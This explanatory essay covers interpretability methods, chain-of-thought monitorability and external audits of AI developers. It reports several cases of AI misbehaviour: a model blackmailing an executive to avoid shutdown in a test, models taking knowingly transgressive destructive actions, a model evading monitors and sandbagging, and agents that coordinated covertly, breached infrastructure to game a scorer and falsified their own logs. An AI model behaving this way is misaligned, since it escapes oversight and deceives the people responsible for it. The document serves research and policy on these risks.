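Amodei wants the scan because he considers behaviour poor evidence about deception. He compares questioning a model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may tell you something but is unreliable. Developers face the same difficulty when they write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that it could but will not. Ordinary tests can support the first kind, but the second is much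 harder to support with tests because the model may recognise them, so interpretability would be most valuable there.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe answers one question that the researcher chooses in advance, such as whether a statement is false. The simplest kind works like a single unit of a neural network. It takes the weighted sum of the activations h, adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability:

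p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

If the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the constant is 0, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Researchers run the model on examples they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's predictions match the labels.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses that information. A probe also tests only for a property that an auditor thought to test for, so a probe for lies won't reveal that a model favours one country's interests.

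Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts that researchers did not specify in advance. Looking at single units does not work well, because most of them respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Amodei explains that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over a combination of units, which researchers call *superposition*.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates the combinations. It converts the activations x of one layer into a much longer list f, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

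f = ReLU(A × x + a)

x̂ = B × f + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts A, a, B and b to make the loss small. The first part of the loss measures how far the rebuilt activations x̂ are from the real ones. The second part is a penalty for using many features, as the entries of f are called. (Researchers also limit the size of the numbers in B, since the autoencoder could otherwise shrink f and enlarge B to avoid the penalty.)

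The researcher's choice of λ affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose it can describe an activation either with a few features whose values add up to 3, leaving an error of 0.5, or with many whose values add up to 8, leaving an error of 0.2. The loss is the error plus λ times the sum of the values. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.8 and 1.0, so training favours the description with few features. With λ = 0.01, they are 0.53 and 0.28, so training favours the one with many.

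The features come without names, so researchers or another AI model read the texts on which a feature is most active and write a label for it. Amodei's examples include "genres of music that express discontent". A statement such as "the feature we have labelled hesitation is active here" can be wrong if the label fits the texts they read but not the others on which the feature is active.

### Tracing how a model gets from Dallas to Austin

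Neither a probe nor a list of features shows how one representation leads to another. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these steps for a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues, whose tracing of an addition problem came up earlier, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in four stages:

1. They trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from sparse features similar to those of an autoencoder.
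2. They ran the prompt and held fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier words influence the current one. They also added correction terms wherever the substitute differed from the original.
3. With these parts fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. A contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection, so an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contribute 2.
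4. They removed the small contributions and grouped features with similar meanings.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the words "capital" and "state" activate features that make the model name a capital. Those features and the Texas features together lead to Austin. A weaker route also leads directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly reasons in two steps and partly takes a shortcut.

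A plausible diagram can still be wrong, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They turned down the Texas features and added the California features from another prompt. If the diagram was right, the model would now name California's capital, and it answered Sacramento. A probe alone cannot provide this evidence, because reading an activation does not show how changing it would affect the model's output.

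| Method | What it needs | What it can tell an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of one property | The activations contain information about this property |
| Sparse autoencoder | A very large sample of activations | A feature with this label is active here |
| Attribution graph | One prompt, and features from a trained substitute | On this prompt, these features led to this answer |
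| Intervention | A claim about a representation | Changing the representation changes the answer in the predicted way |

### How much the methods leave out

Researchers often measure an autoencoder by the share of the variation in activations that it reproduces:

share explained = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − average x‖²)

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported that autoencoders trained on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations. The largest autoencoder could represent up to about 34 million features. Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and 34 million would be at most about 3% of those.

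Sparse autoencoders fail to capture part of a model's activations, and the model performs worse without that part. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with the version rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. An auditor who studies the rebuilt activations is in effect studying this weaker model.

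Attribution graphs are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The method holds attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

For some practical tasks, probes trained on sparse autoencoder features do no better than ordinary probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 data sets, including in conditions that should have favoured the autoencoder features, such as few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoder probes did better on some data sets, but adding them to an analyst's set of methods brought no consistent improvement. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly found that ordinary probes were better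 at recognising harmful requests of a kind absent from the training data.

In these comparisons, the researchers had a known question and labelled examples, the conditions in which probes work best. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model cannot train a probe for it, but may still find something suspicious in an autoencoder's list of features. Even so, the results weakened the case for autoencoders as a general tool. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now judges its methods by whether they help with concrete safety tasks.

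### Reading words that the model does not write

In July 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper way to read a model's intermediate steps, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they calculate how a slight change in the activations would change the network's final layer, at the current word and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a table of numbers J, which they apply to new activations h:

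lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

U is the model's own last step, which gives each piece of a word a score. Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point.

In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" direction and in the "ant" direction, and swapped the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

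The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8". That swap took effect later in the network than the animal swap, so the animal seems to be a separate, earlier step. On 50 questions of this type, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

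The words in the lens account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but this small share has a large effect on the model's answers in this kind of reasoning. The researchers split their representation of an intermediate concept into the part visible in the lens and the rest. Swapping the visible part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they prevented that swap from also changing the visible part. The share of variation explained is therefore a poor guide to how much of the relevant computation a method captures.

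For other tasks, the lens shows little that affects the output. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens directions. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" was visible in the lens in both cases, but only the answer about the author depended on it. When the model broke lines of text at the right length, no number appeared in the lens, although the model must have been tracking the length somehow.

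The researchers acknowledge that a well-practised bad habit might also bypass the lens, and they cannot predict which tasks will. The lens also lists only single pieces of text, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some lists make no sense. The researchers call the method a useful addition to auditing but do not claim that watching the lens is enough.

Its most interesting result for auditors comes from a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The unaltered model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In the other 167 it still behaved well, often giving ethical reasons.

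Changing the model's internals therefore revealed that the ordinary test had made it look slightly safer than it was. This directly addresses the problem of models that recognise a test. Still, the altered model isn't the one that people use, and removing the concept of fiction may change more than its awareness of being tested. Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiment on Claude without access to its weights, although they can view readings from open models on Neuronpedia, a public website.

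### What system cards report

Anthropic has made such experiments part of its pre-release assessments. Its system card for Opus 4.6 has a chapter on suppressing the model's representations of being evaluated, and another on comparing models by their internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, Anthropic later trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview, a later model. The autoencoder's features included "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

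*Section 4a*, a summary of the same model's alignment assessment, reports that features for breaking rules and concealment were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. It also says that interpretability researchers were on the team responsible for a new 24-hour testing period before the model became available in agentic tools inside the company. Interpretability thus contributed to the decision about internal use, though the summary does not suggest that any particular interpretability result would have decided it.

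Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, notes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The card's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A behavioural test could show the destructive action, but not whether the model had misunderstood what it was allowed to do. This distinction matters because clearer instructions help only with a misunderstanding.

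Such findings don't necessarily delay a release. When Anthropic suppressed the signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in earlier models. All Things How reports that the company said this needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it. Interpretability gave readers of the card information they can use, and the company decided how much weight to give it. Amodei had expected tests of this kind to become key to how developers deploy their most capable models. So far they look more like one part of an expert assessment than a threshold that a model must meet.

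### The chain of thought as a second window

Anyone with access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, can read it without a probe or an autoencoder. Developers use a second model to monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour.

A model's written working probably contains real information. When Anthropic's researchers removed the most active J-lens directions at each step, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on mathematical problems it had to answer directly than on the same problems with written working. They infer that the model writes down intermediate results it would otherwise have to hold in its activations. A model may have to use written working on tasks near the limit of its ability.

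On easier tasks, a model's chain of thought can leave things out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in the chain of thought in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, but *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same objection to Anthropic's recent assessments, that a monitor misses whatever never appears in the text.

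Training can also make a model's reasoning less useful to monitor. Developers may train the model to make its reasoning look harmless, or the model may learn to control its reasoning for other reasons. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling this a "substantial decrease". The card defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*). OpenAI measured this both in ordinary conditions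 and in adversarial ones, where it encouraged the model to evade the monitor.

In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitor noticing and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. It is also better at controlling what it writes, scoring 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

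OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, part of this drop could come from misbehaviour that it no longer caught. The adversarial results mostly show what the model can do when instructed to evade a monitor, not whether it would do so unprompted. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

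The design of the network may make this more urgent. An ordinary language model passes each word through its layers once, while a *looped transformer* reuses some of its layers several times. It can therefore do more computation before it writes anything, and less of that computation has to be written down. Forkast attributes Astra's less legible reasoning to a technique of this type. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more cautious about Astra itself, but feared that other companies would follow OpenAI and go further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

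### Could interpretability rule out deception?

A month after Amodei's essay, Nanda (2025), a prominent researcher in the field, argued against relying on interpretability in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He used to believe that only a look inside a model could be trusted, because a clever deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. He now thinks this argument applies a strict standard to behavioural tests but not to interpretability.

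Nanda argues that there are limits to what interpretability tools could ever establish. The tools make errors, and there is usually no list of a model's true concepts to check them against. Above all, it is harder to prove that a model has no circuit for deception than to find one. Nanda asks how much of a model someone would have to understand to be sure it has none: 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model would be plenty, because developers could run only the part they understood. Another answered that published explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they cover. Nanda added that an autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that its labels don't describe, so even the "understood" part might contain something unwanted. The first reader's proposal may become relevant if the tools improve enormously, but it doesn't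 help with today's models.

Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one layer in a set of imperfect defences, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each miss 20% of deceptive models. Together they miss 4% (0.20 × 0.20) if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same models. Nobody has measured how often such failures coincide in real deceptive models, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

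A commenter on Nanda's post points out that companies work much harder to make their models' answers sound friendly than researchers do with their test models. If that effort changes the answers more than the underlying representations, internal readings could be more trustworthy relative to the answers in commercial systems than in experiments. This advantage would shrink if companies started training models against the readings.

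Amodei's position is closer to Nanda's than the titles suggest. Like Nanda, he writes that interpretability isn't "an all-or-nothing matter" and that each advance improves the chances of finding problems. Nanda's post originally attributed to him the stronger view that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but Nanda later corrected this. The two still disagree about how reliable the checks will become. Amodei expects a reliable scan within a decade. Nanda does not expect current research to produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems, through interpretability or any other method, though he admits that AI systems doing the research themselves could change this.

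The evidence since then favours Nanda on reliability. The J-lens is an advance, and it produced the blackmail result with readings that a person can understand. But its creators don't rule out his worry that something harmful might not show up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, a "really boring technique" that works. The lie-detection experiments above showed that even probes can fail badly on kinds of deception they were not trained on.

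### What a regulator could ask for

Amodei opposes legally requiring the scans he hopes for, at least for now, because it is unclear what such a law should require. He wants companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. A regulator could require this today. The disclosures would be more useful if developers had to state, for each finding, which model they examined, on how many prompts, how often changing the representation changed the behaviour as predicted, and what they looked for without success. Otherwise a developer can present one striking feature in a system card without disclosing that most of the search failed.

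A regulator could also require developers to let auditors repeat the work on the company's servers. Computation is no great obstacle for the less demanding methods. The J-lens, for example, needs one table of numbers per layer, calculated once for each model. In a comment on Nanda's post, a researcher who works on controlling untrustworthy AI doubts that readings of a model's internals would convince other people that the model is deceptive. Evidence from an intervention is easier to present because the regulator can see the model's behaviour change.

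Developers could run the same chain-of-thought monitorability tests on every new model and report the results, as OpenAI did for Astra, including when an architecture reduces what the model writes. A rule that demanded harmless-looking reasoning would reward companies for training the model to hide its misbehaviour. Developers should instead have to disclose any training that rewards or penalises the content of the reasoning.

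No current method can prove that a large model contains no deceptive tendency. A rule that required less than proof would still need an agreed measure of coverage, and the J-lens results show why the share of variation explained is a poor one. The methods are also not ready to explain decisions to the people affected. Amodei gives mortgage lending as an example of a market where the law keeps out opaque models because lenders must explain their decisions. At the success rate of Lindsey and colleagues, a lender that relied on attribution graphs would have a satisfying explanation for about one applicant in four.

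## Who checks the developers, and who decides what is published?

Rules on disclosure and access don't settle whether the published information can be trusted. A developer that publishes a report decides what goes into it. If it invites auditors instead, it usually chooses who they are, what they investigate and how much of their findings they may publish. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators have very privileged access and know they give something up in return.

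The auditor's independence matters to the public because hardly anyone can repeat the audit. SCHUFA's customers can add up their own points, but readers of a report on an unreleased language model cannot run the model to check the report's findings.

### A proposal to audit the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in the most advanced developers, because companies have good reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential and interpreting them takes expertise. They propose that outside auditors read the confidential material and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do with a company's accounts. The auditors would verify what the developer says about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

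The audit would cover the company as well as its models. A model can pass every test while thieves copy its weights from a badly secured server, or while staff use it internally without the safeguards the testers examined. Auditors would therefore look at the company's software, hardware and decision-making. They would consider four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

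Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Baseline for all frontier developers, equal to the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
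| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access as the level and scope of the audit increased. This could include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of its decisions and interviews with staff. Some of the most sensitive material might go only to a few members of the audit team, who would read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, though the auditors would have to trust the summary.

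Only AAL-4 would let auditors rule out serious deception, so a company might still deceive its auditors at the levels feasible today. Those audits would make lying harder, though, because the company would have to keep its story consistent across documents, systems and interviews.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties to the developer and to wait before moving from auditing to working for a developer, or the reverse. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen the scope if they found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would read the full report, while the public might get a shortened or redacted version. Conclusions would lapse once the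 facts behind them changed, for example if the company modified the model.

A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues model it on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

The weak point of these audits is that the company under audit usually pays for them. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of this arrangement in an appendix, along with alternatives that they want people to explore urgently. Some of the group have an interest in the matter because they work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

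### Three investigators, six days and seven questions

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much depends on the agreed scope. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation of the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried it out at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

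OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question, and the others resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations.

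The agreement excluded whether the breach was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July 2026. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

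Whether the breach was part of a pattern became important in November, when California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged in the suit that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The investigators could not have confirmed or refuted that allegation under the terms they had accepted.

They still found out a great deal within these limits. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about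 700 joined the attack.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags. They did not simply submit them, because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and detect the cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. But OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so as far as the investigators could tell, the calculated flags would have been enough.

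Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The investigators found only small experiments, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler cases. An auditor who relies on a developer's logs therefore has to consider that the AI may have tampered with them, even if the developer is honest.

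The investigators were originally supposed to make only one visit. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search. Without the third visit, they would have had to rely on the company's first selection. To check how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

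Six days were also far too short to read everything. Many transcripts contained millions of word pieces. Suppose each had only one million, or about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours for one transcript and

1,300 × 50 = 65,000 hours

for all of them, more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues cannot exclude that it misled them. An auditor with a different company's model would at least not have had to ask a participant for its account.

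About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could study what the model had done but could not test what it would do in different circumstances.

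OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and cut some context about how the internal model was trained and used. Readers can't see the original, but Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

The auditors also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI's openness. A developer can evidently influence a report without a veto if auditors hope that it, or its competitors, will invite them again.

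### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

An investigation after an accident starts late, but an *embedded evaluator* can watch a model during training. This is an outside assessor who works inside the developer, with access to its staff and to non-public models and information. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised such evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI followed within days and spoke of "editorial independence", and its head, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

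Reuters reported in October that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two anonymous sources, who were familiar with the talks, said that the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks had apparently changed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The contract is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts, but contracts of this kind were already in use and do not show what the companies wanted for embedded evaluators.

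Both companies objected to the report, but their replies did not rebut all of it. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The disagreement is partly about terms, because a company that gives up the right to approve a report can still redact the sentences that make it convincing.

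Evaluators published their own conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The evaluators ask for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the letter also says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

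Anthropic's first choice does not meet that last condition. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. The two have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work. Faculty may still do the work well, but it would be reporting on an important partner of its parent company. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially.

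### The agreements so far

On 15 October Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that comes much closer to what Amodei had promised. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can criticise these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

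METR does not get customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third is more of a loss because the architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning anyone can read, which is the concern about looped transformers.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of rights for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier and has similar publication rights but far more access. Anthropic decides who moves up, so new evaluators have a reason to make a good impression on the company.

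OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
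- Transluce is spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is using interpretability tools to monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research has the best-documented terms. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe its own limits an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions under which Transluce's staff work.

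Critics soon pointed out that assessors have less access than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly will probably not use that route. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

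Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual team members. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is less extensive than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also quotes three safety researchers, recently fired by OpenAI, who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. They think the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. The three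 are former employees with a grievance, but the published terms support their point about access.

### What a company may reasonably keep secret

Developers have a serious case for confidentiality. An auditor's report, like a developer's own disclosures, can reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and evaluators take what they learn with them when they leave. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having staff observe the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Having staff observe would make it hard for employees to speak frankly to an evaluator. Barring simultaneous work would protect secrets with little loss of independence, though it would strain a small profession.

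Confidentiality also benefits the public to some extent. If developers feared that every document they shared would be published, they would show evaluators less, and the evaluators would understand less.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, details of how OpenAI trained its internal research model might help a competitor, but they might also explain why the agents were so persistent and so ready to cooperate. Neither the company nor the evaluator is well placed to decide whether such a fact should be published, since the company gains from silence and the evaluator may underestimate the commercial damage.

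An opinion piece in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm. The evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement would remain public. This is a good division of labour, because a company can rarely claim that the conclusion is a trade secret. For example, METR could report that a model sabotages its own training without saying how many chips OpenAI used. Someone other than the company would need to appoint the reviewer, and none of the agreements described here creates such a position.

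### What the rules guarantee

These arrangements are voluntary, and their terms vary by evaluator. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Reuters it does not specify how the evaluations should work. OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its November agreements. thezvi thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord while falling short of Altman's pledge.

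California's SB 53 is legally binding but does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed US federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | METR's findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute |
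| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | A narrow review of one chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff for four months | Two reports, with confidential information removed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Findings, but no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| White House accord | Left open | Left open | Left open |
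| California's SB 53 | No duty to have one | None guaranteed | A description of the part that evaluators played, from large developers |

The developer picked the auditor in every arrangement that names one. A law could instead let a public body assign auditors or accredit the ones a developer may choose from. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because they doubt that governments alone have the necessary expertise and speed. They also suggest that governments buy AI only from audited developers, which would create demand for audits without requiring all developers to be audited.

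Lawmakers would also have to decide how many auditors should work inside the developer. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal with a large number of outside auditors who see less but are more independent. The two groups can do different tasks. Comparing a model's answers for men and women requires only queries, so a university or a consumer group could do it from outside. Finding out whether agents are misbehaving in a training run requires somebody on the inside, and the terms of publication matter most for that work.
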